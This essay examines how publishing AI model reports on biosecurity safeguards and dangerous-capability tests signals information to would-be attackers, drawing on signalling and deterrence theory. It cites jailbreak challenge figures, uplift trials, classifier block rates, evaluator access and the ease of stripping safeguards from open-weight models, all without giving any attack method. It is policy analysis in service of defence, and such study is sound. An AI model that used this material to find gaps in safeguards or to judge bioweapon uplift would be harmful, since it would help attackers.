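# Signalling effects of publishing AI safeguard and biosafety test results

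## What AI developers publish about biological risk, and who reads it

Companies that build large AI models usually publish a technical document with each major release, most often called a "system card" or "model card". The term "model report" covers both. These reports describe what the model can do, how the company tested it and what protections surround it. Most leading developers now include a section on biology, because a model that helps a scientist plan an experiment might also help someone make a biological weapon. That section may cover how well the model performs on tasks close to weapons work, and how well the company's safeguards (measures that stop or detect misuse) withstand attempts to get past them.

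Anyone can read a model report, including people who want to cause harm. A published test result is therefore also a signal, meaning an observable act or statement from which others infer something the sender knows and they do not. The developer has seen its safeguards succeed and fail in testing. A would-be attacker, who has not seen those tests, may decide what to do based partly on what the developer chose to publish.

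In a laboratory, "biosafety" means preventing accidents, such as a leak or an infected worker, and "biosecurity" means preventing deliberate misuse. AI developers' "safety evaluations" in biology mostly concern deliberate harm, so they belong with biosecurity despite the name.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 report of May 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under protections it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It designed these protections for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was such a model, though it had not concluded that it was. With the release, the company published *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the measures, and *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which contains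 its case that they were good enough.

Before ASL-3, Anthropic relied mainly on training its models to refuse dangerous requests. ASL-3 added classifiers, separate AI models that scan users' messages and the model's answers and block a narrow range of dangerous content as it appears. Slower classifiers review past conversations for misuse that got through. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption, and Anthropic checks who they are. The company also pays outsiders who report jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to ignore its restrictions), hires firms to watch forums and black markets for them, and retrains the classifiers when it learns of one. Developers can also ban users they catch misusing a model.

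A hostile reader could learn a fair amount from the two documents:

- Getting past the classifiers is not the end of the matter, since later monitoring may still pick the conversation up.
- Skilled people found the classifiers hard to break. Anthropic ran a public challenge against an earlier version, using eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 participants who got past the classifiers on the first question, four managed all eight, and those four needed about 50 hours on average.
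- A successful break may yield little. Anthropic asked 24 novices to write a plan for acquiring a virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model with no safeguards, and eight had the safeguarded model plus a working jailbreak built by an expert. The jailbreak group scored about the same as the internet group.
- A break is worth money to someone who reports it. Anthropic offered up to $26,000, which it worked out as $520 an hour for a jailbreak that takes 50 hours to find.
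- Coverage is uneven. At launch the new classifiers dealt only with biological weapons, and Anthropic wrote that its protection was lower against threats that need only a little help from a model.

Anthropic also redacted the public version of its safeguards report, citing "information that could enable threat actors" as one reason. It did not say which weapons or which routes to them worried it most, "to avoid inadvertently increasing the likelihood of attempted misuse". So at least one developer has considered how its reports might affect attackers when deciding what to publish.

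Published test figures can make safeguards look stronger or weaker than they are. The 50-hour figure comes from an older system, and Anthropic warned that the classifiers it actually deployed were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, and so might be less robust. The virus-planning trial had eight people in each group, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the jailbreak and internet groups. Anthropic also cautioned against assuming that the result holds for other jailbreaks. The classifiers blocked only 64.6% of the items in one public question set on hazardous knowledge, but that set deliberately excludes the most dangerous questions, so the figure does not mean that a third of dangerous questions get through. The classifiers blocked every prompt from Anthropic's own attack-planning trial.

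### Capabilities, safeguards and recorded misuse

Most of the May 2025 safeguards report consists of safeguard evaluations, which test how well safeguards hold against people trying to misuse the model. Capability evaluations test what the model can do. Some of these are benchmarks, sets of questions with fixed answers that a computer can grade. In red-teaming, experts play the part of an attacker and judge how much the model helps them. Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who do not, and the difference in how well they do is called "uplift". Developers also publish accounts of misuse they detected after release, as Anthropic did in September 2026. These accounts describe what real users tried and how the company responded, whereas safeguard and capability evaluations are staged tests.

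A high capability score suggests to an attacker that a model is worth having, while a strong safeguard result suggests that it will be hard to get any use out of. Developers sometimes publish both kinds of result in the same report. An appendix to one of Anthropic's safeguard reports, for example, includes a capability finding from its virus-planning trial, in which novices with the unprotected model did significantly better than both other groups.

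Some scoring rules also make it hard to distinguish ignorance from refusal. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, includes several biology tests that mark any answer that does not match the reference as wrong and do not count refusals separately. A low score could therefore mean that the model did not know the answers or that it declined to give them. Refusals are also an imperfect guide to danger. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark called SPIKE-Bench, whether a model refused was a poor predictor of the risk posed by the protein sequences it produced.

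### A biology section from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has a very different balance, with capability evaluation filling nearly all of its roughly sixteen-page biology and chemistry section. Fable and Mythos are two versions of one model. Fable is public and has safeguards that block much of biology, while Mythos is for vetted users.

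On two long virology planning tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting questions, it scored 0.58 against an expert average of 0.22. Biology experts who red-teamed the model gave it a median uplift rating of 2 on a scale of 0 to 4, meaning its help saves an expert meaningful time. Anthropic treats the model as able to help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It judged that the model could not replace the rare specialists needed to make a novel weapon, because it had few original ideas, its plans were over-optimistic, and it made errors that only a knowledgeable user tends to catch.

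The biology section has very little on safeguards. Anthropic lists the same kinds of measure as in 2025 and gives no block rates or red-teaming hours. The cybersecurity chapter of the same document does have sections on how much the safeguards cover and how robust they are. Anthropic puts its fuller discussion of protections in a separate risk report, last published in August 2026, again with redactions. But someone who read only the biology section would learn in detail what the model can do and very little about how hard it would be to misuse.

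News about safeguards now also reaches the public through product announcements. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), Anthropic told users that a narrower filter had cut the number of biology queries handed to a weaker model by about 85%. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), biology blocks fell by about another 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, and Anthropic described the newer safeguards as equally robust. The company wrote these notices for customers annoyed by false alarms. An attacker who misses the claim about robustness could read the same figures as a sign that the company is relaxing its safeguards.

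### How much the developers disclose

The most systematic review of what developers report about biology comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the latest model reports of eight developers in June 2025 and sorted the biology tests by type.

| Developer and model | Benchmarks | Other biology tests |
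|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 4 | 6 (three uplift trials or red-team exercises, two tests graded by hand, one of unclear format) |
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini | 2 | 2 open-ended tests |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 1 open-ended test |
| Meta, Llama 4 | no detail | red-teaming mentioned, no detail |
| xAI, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek | none found | none found |

Benchmarks made up between 40% and 80% of the tests at the three companies that gave details. Ho and Berg considered them the only results an outsider could clearly interpret, because the benchmarks' makers publish the method and usually some sample questions. But models had already reached near-perfect scores on most of them, and it is hard to say what a near-perfect score on a quiz means for someone trying to make a weapon in a laboratory.

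An outsider could learn very little about the remaining tests. In one uplift trial, for example, Anthropic set its threshold for significant additional risk at five times the performance of people using only the internet. That baseline was 25%, so the threshold would be 125%, and the company had not published the grading scheme or range of possible scores that might explain this. Anthropic was nonetheless the most forthcoming of the eight companies. Ho and Berg accepted that some of the secrecy guards against information hazards, which are risks of harm from spreading true information. But they doubted that this explained all of it, since companies also left out details of no obvious use to an attacker, such as how hard the testers had pushed the model to perform. Readers therefore have to take the companies at their word, and a company has some incentive to test lightly or report less than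 it found.

That count describes models that are now well out of date, and some of what it found has since changed. More companies now run their own biosecurity tests, and *BioTIER* (2026), a July paper that introduces a refusal benchmark, found that most frontier firms do. Meta, which gave no detail in 2025, described public and private tests in *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate headings for biological capabilities (pages 7 to 22), threat modelling and safeguards. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), Turner picked out several of the biological tests as ones he had not seen before. In one, the model has to predict the outcomes of 21 experiments that scientists have not yet made public. Reporting standards such as *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) and new legal duties also push developers towards fuller reporting.

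Outside testers have also begun to publish results on safeguards, sometimes including failures. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) disclosed that an early test version, with the outer classifiers switched off, had rarely refused requests in one hazardous category. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them, and the versions with full production safeguards had refused them throughout. SecureBio published the report two weeks after the launch, when the weakness no longer existed.

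The complaint that thresholds are unclear still applies. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November system card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the company that the model fell short of its upper biology threshold but could not tell what score would have crossed it. Developers publish much more about biology than they did in mid-2025, but it is still hard to work out how they get from test results to a decision.

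### The readers

In a May 2025 document, Anthropic named its intended audience as other AI developers, policymakers, civil society and the general public. It also used the document to invite experienced jailbreakers to apply to its reward programme. Customers, especially those in medicine and biology, want to know what the safeguards will stop them from doing. Regulators check whether a company has kept its commitments. Rival developers can copy methods and compare their own results, and researchers look for flaws in the tests.

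The hostile readers also vary. Anthropic's lower biology threshold chiefly concerns lone individuals and small groups with little training. Terrorist groups may have more money, people and patience. A working scientist with concealed aims already has the skills and perhaps a laboratory, and might qualify for the vetted version of a model. States have the most resources and depend least on any one company's product. They can train their own models or use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, leaving the developer unable to enforce safeguards. Anthropic's 2025 standard for protecting its models from theft covered attacks by terrorist organisations but not by state programmes that specifically target the company.

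These readers can draw opposite conclusions from the same sentence. For example, Anthropic's remark that Mythos 5.1 makes errors that only knowledgeable users catch should discourage a novice but might encourage a trained virologist.

### Four possible effects

Publication might deter attackers by persuading them that an attempt will fail or take too much time or effort. The 50-hour figure could deter someone with little skill and little time. Publication might also attract attackers. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*, an ordinary business news story, carried Anthropic's assessment that Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor, and some of its readers may never have thought of using an AI model that way.

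Displacement means that the attacker moves to another tool, target or method instead of giving up. Four of the eight developers in Ho and Berg's survey had published nothing on biological testing, and an attacker put off by Anthropic's safeguards might try a model from one of those four next. The defender still gains if that model is much less capable, but gains little or nothing if it is nearly as good. Finally, publication might inform attackers by giving them knowledge that makes an attempt more likely to succeed, such as which layers of defence exist or which parts of the work a model does badly.

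A report's effect will depend a good deal on what the reader already believed. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that effective jailbreaks for most AI models were widely and publicly available. A reader who knew this and assumed it applied to Claude would have found the ASL-3 report discouraging. A reader who thought chatbots were useless for serious biology could have learned from the same report that one of them, with its safeguards off, helped novices plan considerably better than the internet did.

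## When an adversary has reason to believe a published safety claim

A published claim that a model's safeguards are robust gives an attacker no information if a developer with weak safeguards would have published the same claim. Economists and political scientists have studied this problem for more than fifty years, mostly in the context of job applicants and governments, and have found fairly exact conditions under which a reader should believe a sender who has reason to mislead. A bare claim that safeguards are strong meets few of these conditions, though some of the evidence that developers publish alongside it meets more.

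### Costly signals

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard account, in which an employer cannot tell in advance how productive an applicant will be. Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others are worth 2. Counting time and effort as well as money, *y* units of education cost a less productive applicant *y* and a more productive one *y*/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive applicant would net 0.5 by studying (2 minus 1.5) and 1 by not studying, so does not study. A more productive applicant nets 1.25 by studying (2 minus 0.75) and would net 1 by not studying, so studies. The employer can then tell exactly which applicants are more productive from their education, even though education does not make them more productive in this example. Any cut-off between 1 and 2 has the same effect.

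An adversary has reason to believe a published safety claim only if making it is harder or more expensive for a developer with weak safeguards than for one with strong safeguards. In Spence's hiring model, if applicants don't differ in this way, they all make the same choice and the employer learns nothing.

Any developer can call its safeguards "robust" at almost no expense, whether or not they are. A thousand hours of red-teaming is expensive, but equally so for developers with weak and strong safeguards, so paying for it doesn't show which kind a developer has. The results are better evidence, provided that the developer would have had to publish bad ones. A bounty for breaking the safeguards is also better evidence, because a developer with weak safeguards would have to pay it more often. However, rewards on the scale that Anthropic offered in 2025 would hardly trouble a large company.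 The main deterrent to offering a bounty on weak safeguards is therefore the embarrassment of repeated breaks, which arises only if people hear about them.

Spence's employer also finds out later how well each recruit performs, and corrects its beliefs. Attackers get much less of this feedback, because people who misuse a model successfully have good reason to keep quiet, and often only the developer sees the attempts that fail. Spence set aside senders who return to the market often enough to care about their reputation, but AI developers do return that often. If a company that publishes a model report every few months were caught making a false claim, readers would lose some trust in all its reports. This gives readers a modest reason to believe even an unchecked statement, especially from a developer with a record of reporting its own bad results.

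In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) studied how governments can convince a rival that they would fight. A government can sink costs by paying up front for something like a troop mobilisation, or it can tie its hands by creating a penalty that it will suffer only if it backs down, such as voters' anger at a broken promise. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands.

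A sunk cost may be the same for every sender, in which case it persuades only if senders whose claims are true gain more from being believed than those whose claims are false. For example, a government that cares a great deal about a territory will accept a loss that an indifferent one will not. With safeguards and attackers, the incentives are probably reversed. A developer whose safeguards would fail gains most from attackers staying away, so it might spend more than a developer with strong safeguards would to make its safeguards look strong.

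Tied-hands signals, in which a developer faces a penalty if its claim is exposed as false, look more promising. A developer with weak safeguards will avoid a false claim if the chance of exposure, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds what it would gain from being believed. For example, using invented figures, if being believed is worth $10 million and exposure would cost $50 million, the chance of exposure has to be above one in five. It therefore matters which statements carry a penalty. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's AI law and keeps a separate policy. A sceptical reader should give more weight to whichever document the company could face penalties for breaching.

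### Signals, indices and cheap talk

Spence took the word "signal" from the political scientist Robert Jervis, whose *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) contrasts signals with indices. For Jervis, a signal has its meaning by convention, and a liar can send it as easily as an honest person can. An index is behaviour that observers believe is hard to fake because it is closely tied to the sender's real abilities or intentions. Spence used the terms a little differently, reserving "index" for attributes an applicant cannot change, such as age.

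In Jervis's sense, "our safeguards are robust" is a signal, while a score on a public benchmark that anyone with access to the model can rerun is close to an index. Attackers therefore have more reason to believe what a developer publishes about a model's capabilities than about its safeguards. This is awkward because the capability results are more likely to attract them. Jervis also warned that senders learn to manipulate an index once they know that others rely on it. For example, a developer could tune its filters to block one well-known set of test questions but not similar ones.

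Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if it costs the sender nothing and nobody can check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that cheap talk can still carry some information if the sender and the reader want similar things. The sender does not report exactly what it knows, only which of several ranges the truth falls in. The more similar their interests are, the more the reader can learn. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist, but confirmed the theorem and supplied a correct proof.)

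In a standard example, the strength of the safeguards is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The reader wants an accurate estimate, the developer wants the estimate to be too high by a fixed amount *b*, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the estimate and the one it wants. If *b* is 0.1, the developer can credibly say only whether the strength is above or below 0.3. Once *b* reaches 0.25, no message carries any information. Even when *b* is smaller, the theory does not guarantee an informative outcome, because there is always another equilibrium in which the reader ignores everything the developer writes.

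A developer and a regulator both want to avoid a catastrophe, although the developer would usually also like lighter supervision. Unchecked statements between them may convey little more than broad categories, such as whether a model's safeguards meet a named standard. The developer has almost no interests in common with an attacker. It would like the attacker to think that the safeguards are excellent whether or not they are, so an attacker with no other evidence should ignore the claim.

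### How far a claim should move a reader

Most real safety claims are some evidence of strong safeguards, but not proof. Suppose a reader gives 50% odds that a developer's safeguards are strong. Developers with strong safeguards always describe them as robust. Developers with weak ones do so 80% of the time, and the rest are too honest, or too worried about the consequences, to make the claim. Among 100 developers with strong safeguards and 100 with weak ones, 180 will claim robustness, and 100 of those will have strong safeguards. The claim should therefore raise the reader's belief from 50% to only about 56%.

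Now suppose an outside tester passes every strong system and 10% of weak ones. Of the same 200 systems, 110 pass, and 100 of those are strong, so a pass raises the reader's confidence that a system is strong from 50% to 91%. Adding the developer's own claim, if it is independent of the test result, raises that confidence only to 93%.

The strength of the evidence is the ratio between how often strong and weak developers can produce it, which is 1.25 to 1 for the claim and 10 to 1 for the test. The test's strength depends almost entirely on the 10% pass rate for weak systems, which is also the figure outsiders are least able to observe. If the reader thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the tester would approve any system, a weak system passes 40% of the time, and the reader's belief that the developer is strong rises to only 71%. If weak developers could quietly hire three honest testers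 and publish only the best result, 27% of them could show a pass, and that belief would rise to only 79%.

### One statement, several audiences

The discussion so far has assumed a single reader. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) studied a sender who has to make the same statement to two audiences, and found that the second audience can make the statement more or less believable. In their model, the sender will tell the truth in public if honesty leaves it at least as well off as lying would, once the effects on both audiences are combined.

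Suppose a developer with weak safeguards would gain 2 by fooling attackers but lose 3 by fooling a regulator, who will eventually find out. It would lie to attackers in private, but a public lie would leave it worse off by 1, so in public it tells the truth. Attackers can therefore believe a public statement that they should ignore if it were made privately. If fooling attackers gained it 5 instead, the developer would lie in public, and the regulator would lose the honest answer it could have had in private. Farrell and Gibbons called the first effect discipline and the second subversion.

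When a regulator's scrutiny keeps developers honest, public claims of strong safeguards are believable only because developers with weak safeguards admit the weakness, and attackers can read those admissions. Reporting confidentially to the regulator keeps the weakness from attackers, but then the regulator's scrutiny no longer makes the developer's public claims believable.

A real safety claim has more than two audiences. It should reassure regulators, impress customers and discourage attackers. Many customers want protection from misuse but also want fewer of their own questions blocked. Since its stock market listing in November 2026, Anthropic has also had to consider shareholders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains the company's strategy in terms of rival firms that copy its methods, job candidates who admire its practices, and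 a public that can supervise AI better once it has seen detailed analyses of the risks. His explanation leaves out attackers, who can read the same analyses.

A high score on a dangerous-capability test may persuade a customer in medicine or biology that the model is worth paying for, and an attacker that it is worth trying to misuse. A regulator may take the score as evidence of candid testing, or as grounds for stricter rules. The developer benefits from attracting customers and perhaps from appearing candid to regulators, so it has reasons to publish the score even if it worries about attackers.

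### Anthropic's release pause of November 2026

Amodei published that essay on 30 November. Most of it argues for laws to slow the development of the most advanced AI, and part of it lists steps that Anthropic had already taken voluntarily. One was to pause the general release of new frontier models until the company could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

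The essay also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks to the pretraining of Anthropic's next model, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that this delay was mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. CyberScoop's opening paragraphs described the two delays as a single six-week delay to a release, but Amodei tied the release pause to the quality of the classifiers, not to a date. This confusion matters for signalling because many people will have read the news and not the essay.

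The pause looks like a costly signal. A company that holds back a finished product loses sales and may lose its lead, and Amodei called the delays to release and internal use "costly". But outsiders must rely largely on Anthropic's own account of how large the cost was, and Anthropic has an interest in being believed. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders cannot confirm that the company departed from it. It also notes that Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and that its shares rose about 7% on the day of the essay. The rise is poor evidence either way, since index funds had to buy the stock that day.

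The commentary does accept that there was some delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. That risk makes the disclosure a good example of a tied-hands signal. However, the passage the commentary quotes from the prospectus is about pretraining, so it does not corroborate the release pause.

The pause is better evidence that the classifiers fell short than that Anthropic is a careful company. A less careful company might also accept some delay in order to look careful, since Amodei describes how a reputation for responsible practice helps with hiring, and sometimes with customers and the press. But few companies would invent a problem with their classifiers, because a developer with good classifiers and a finished model would normally want to sell it. A company might blame its classifiers for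 a launch that was late for another reason, such as a shortage of computing power, but on balance the admission is probably true.

The better-supported conclusion is also the one attackers care about more, but they learned less from it than it might seem. Amodei was comparing the classifiers with what *more capable* models would need, so they may still have been adequate for the models already on sale. The quoted passage does not specify whether the weakness concerned biology, hacking or something else. Most importantly, Anthropic was withholding the models for which the classifiers were not good enough, so the public could not misuse them. The same admission about a model that stayed on sale would have been far more useful to an attacker. The remaining danger is probably that a hasty reader concludes that Claude in general is poorly protected and tries to misuse it.

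The pause could also make a later release more informative. People learn nothing about a company's safeguards from a launch if it always launches on schedule, but once it has held models back because of its classifiers, they can reasonably infer from the next launch that the classifiers have improved. How much they can infer depends on the standard, and critics rightly point out that Anthropic decides for itself when the classifiers are good enough. It is also now under pressure from investors. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company's value had fallen to about $1.3 trillion from $2 trillion on its first day of trading.

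### Who can vouch for safeguards without describing them

An outside evaluator can examine sensitive evidence and publish only its conclusions. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it uses this approach because some of its safety information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It set four requirements for evaluators, which Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists as expertise, independence from the company, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks.

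METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, is the furthest along of these evaluators. Six of its staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, but METR can state publicly whether it thinks each redaction was justified. METR had earlier read the unredacted text of a 2025 report on the risk that a model might sabotage its developer's work, and judged that the redactions were justified on balance. This gave readers of the public version some assurance that the redactions were not hiding bad news, without revealing what had been removed.

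The arrangement for biology is weaker. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, describes three tiers of access. In October, SecureBio was reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report under the lowest tier, in which evaluators do narrowly defined work and need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review. In the meantime, a favourable review would still be some evidence of safety, but readers could not tell whether an unfavourable one would have been published.

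There are other limits on independence, and several of them apply beyond Anthropic:

- The companies choose their reviewers. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open in the negotiations, according to one person familiar with them.
- In SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, the organisation writes that access varies between developers, that companies often set the scope of the tests themselves, and that nothing obliges them to act on the findings.
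- Redactions can remove the evidence that matters most. According to the techtrenches.dev commentary, METR's November report on the pace of AI progress inside Anthropic appeared without most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.
- Mowshowitz welcomes the embedded evaluators but thinks that, in practice, they have received less than the employee-like access the companies promised.

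Government institutes do not depend on a developer for income, which makes them harder to capture, and they may know things about real threats that a nonprofit does not. But governments also buy AI, promote their own AI industries and keep secrets. SecureBio describes how this made the first public release of Fable, in mid-2026, hard to interpret. Officials worried that users could get around the model's safeguards and said so through informal channels. The Commerce Department then reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions. Outsiders could see that officials took the worry seriously, because they acted on it even though doing so had downsides. But unless officials explain what changed, outsiders cannot tell from the lifting of the restrictions whether the safeguards had improved.

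A public bounty that anyone can enter avoids the problem of hand-picked testers, but the developer still writes the rules and decides what counts as a break. If nobody wins the prize, the safeguards may be strong, or few skilled people may have tried, so readers need to know how many took part, how long they spent and how many succeeded. A developer can publish all three figures without describing any successful method. Anthropic's 2025 challenge was fairly persuasive because the company reported that four people had completed it.

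A seal of approval is the simplest form of outside check. SecureBio reports that Virginia has ordered a study of a scheme in which expert bodies would test AI systems that companies submit voluntarily and award a seal to those that comply. A seal would give attackers no technical help. Its value as evidence would depend on how often a weak system could earn one, which corresponds to the 10% figure in the earlier example.

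How far a published pass persuades an attacker depends partly on how often the attacker thinks evaluators approve weak safeguards. An attacker who regards evaluators, governments and AI companies as a single establishment will assume that they approve almost anything, so a pass will barely change that person's mind. A blocked request or a banned account is likely to be more convincing.

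## What publicised safeguards must do to deter an attack

An attacker who believes a developer's safeguards are strong may still go ahead, depending on what they want, what they fear and what other tools are available.

### Denial, punishment and restraint

The political scientist Glenn Snyder set out the two classic forms of deterrence in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Deterrence by denial convinces an attacker that the attack will fail, while deterrence by punishment convinces them that it will bring consequences they are unwilling to accept. A classifier that blocks questions about dangerous viruses supports denial, and monitoring that could lead the police to a user supports punishment. On its own, a developer can do little more to punish someone than close their account, which would hardly deter a person prepared to make a weapon. Any deterrent effect of model reports therefore comes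 mostly from denial.

The US Defense Department added a third form of deterrence, encouraging restraint, in U.S. Strategic Command's *Deterrence Operations Joint Operating Concept* (2006). The defender tries to convince adversaries that holding back will lead to an outcome they can accept. Without that assurance, deterrence can fail even against an adversary who expects to lose. Before the Second World War, many senior Japanese officers thought that a war with the United States would probably end in defeat, but Japan's leaders considered war a lesser evil than losing raw materials and international standing.

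In 1991 the United States used all three forms to discourage Iraq from using chemical weapons. It deployed defences against Iraqi missiles, so that an attack would achieve less. President George H. W. Bush warned in a letter that Americans would "demand the strongest possible response". The coalition also made clear that it aimed only to liberate Kuwait, which gave Saddam Hussein a reason not to escalate. Iraq did not use chemical weapons against the coalition, though that doesn't show which, if any, of the three measures mattered.

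The attacker's choice can be written as a simple inequality. The attacker goes ahead if

*p* × *V* − *q* × *C* > *R*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* the value of succeeding, *q* the chance of getting caught, *C* the cost of getting caught, and *R* the value of doing nothing. All five are the attacker's own estimates. Denial lowers *p*, punishment raises *q* or *C*, and encouraging restraint raises *R*. A report on safeguards can change *p* and *q* but has almost no effect on *R*. Strategic Command's planners noted that non-state attackers often find the status quo intolerable, which would put *R* well below zero, and that some see violence as a benefit in itself. Even a poor chance of success may look worthwhile to such people.

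### Four requirements of a deterrent message

The four requirements in National Defense University's *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* (2026) are capability, communication, comprehension and credibility. The defender must be able to do what it threatens, and the message must reach the adversary, who must understand it and believe it. (Tune (2026), in *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*, an official account of the framework's launch, lists "commitment" in place of comprehension.)

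Comprehension is easy to overlook when the message is a technical document. A reader who thinks Anthropic's 64.6% block rate means that a third of dangerous questions get through has received the message and may well believe it, but has misunderstood it. Governments have established channels for noticing and correcting such mistakes, but an AI developer publishes to everyone at once and gets no reply from the readers it most wants to discourage.

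An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, stresses that the adversary, not the defender, decides whether deterrence works. A safeguard that performs very well in tests will not deter people who think it is weak. Reputation alone may deter quite a few people from attacking a weak safeguard until someone breaks it.

### Deterrence and disruption

A safeguard disrupts an attack by obstructing it, whether or not the attacker knows the safeguard exists. A classifier, for example, blocks the same request from a user who has read every model report and from one who has read none. The developer gets this benefit without publishing anything, so publication can add only deterrence. Publication may also reduce disruption, because a developer can't block or catch an attacker who has gone elsewhere.

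The two effects overlap in practice. National Defense University's *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence* argues that disruption influences how adversaries think as well as what they can do. A user whose requests keep failing may conclude that the project is hopeless and drop it. This deterrence comes from experience and doesn't need a published report, so publicising safeguards should be compared with running the same safeguards quietly and letting attackers discover them by trying.

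### Five premises

For publication to prevent an attack through deterrence, five things must be true of the same would-be attacker:

1. The attacker hears about the safeguard.
2. The attacker believes that it works.
3. The attacker cares about failure or arrest.
4. The attacker has no good substitute for the guarded model.
5. Nothing else would have stopped the attacker anyway.

The argument needs all five premises to hold, which makes it more fragile than any single premise. If each premise held for 70% of would-be attackers, independently of the others, all five would hold for only about 17%. But the premises are not independent, and different ones fail for a lone novice, an organised group and a state weapons programme.

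A publicised safeguard can deter only people who hear about it. A lone novice is unlikely to read a long technical report and more likely to see a headline, a forum post or nothing at all. An organised group can assign someone to read it, but that person may not be the one who decides whether to attack. Strategic Command's planners distinguished the leaders who order an attack, the people who fund or supply it and the person who carries it out. They also noted that in a loose network, local cells may choose their own targets and timing. A discouraging report could therefore work at several points. For example, a backer who thinks the plan is a waste of money can end it. A state programme will almost certainly know what developers publish.

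A published claim about safeguards can deter an attacker only if the attacker believes it. The novice has little means of checking a claim and will probably go by reputation or by what happens to their first few requests. The group could test the safeguards, but doing so would expose it to the developer's monitoring. A state can run its own tests through accounts with no obvious link to it, so it barely needs the report. Confidence also varies from person to person, and some readers who learn that only four people completed Anthropic's 2025 jailbreaking challenge will expect to succeed too.

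Safeguards deter only attackers who care about the consequences. Nearly everyone who plans an attack wants it to succeed, so denial has some deterrent effect on individuals, groups and states. Punishment is less dependable. An attacker who expects to die will not fear prison afterwards, though an arrest beforehand would still stop the plan. A group also has money, members and supporters to lose if one careless user leads the police to the rest. Banning an account would not deter a government, although others can threaten a state's territory and assets.

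How attackers respond to uncertainty also depends on their attitude to risk. At the end of the Cold War, American planners assumed that uncertainty about the US response would make an adversary more cautious. Strategic Command's planners pointed out that this holds only for adversaries who dislike risk, and that those who like it may see uncertainty as an opportunity. They expected denial to matter more against risk-takers, who tend to discount the penalties the United States might impose. A heavily redacted account of a developer's monitoring might therefore encourage a reckless graduate student, even if it would worry a cautious one.

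### How good the substitutes are

The fourth premise is the one on which there is most evidence, and much of it is unfavourable to deterrence.

In 2026 RAND, a US research institute, reported on tests of several open-weight models. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biology, said the models' capabilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models and described removing their safeguards as "pretty trivial and low-cost". Guerra thinks many capable actors could obtain a capable open-weight model and remove its refusals. Guerra added that information from a model is one small step in a long process, and that an attacker would still have to obtain materials and then make, test and release a working agent.

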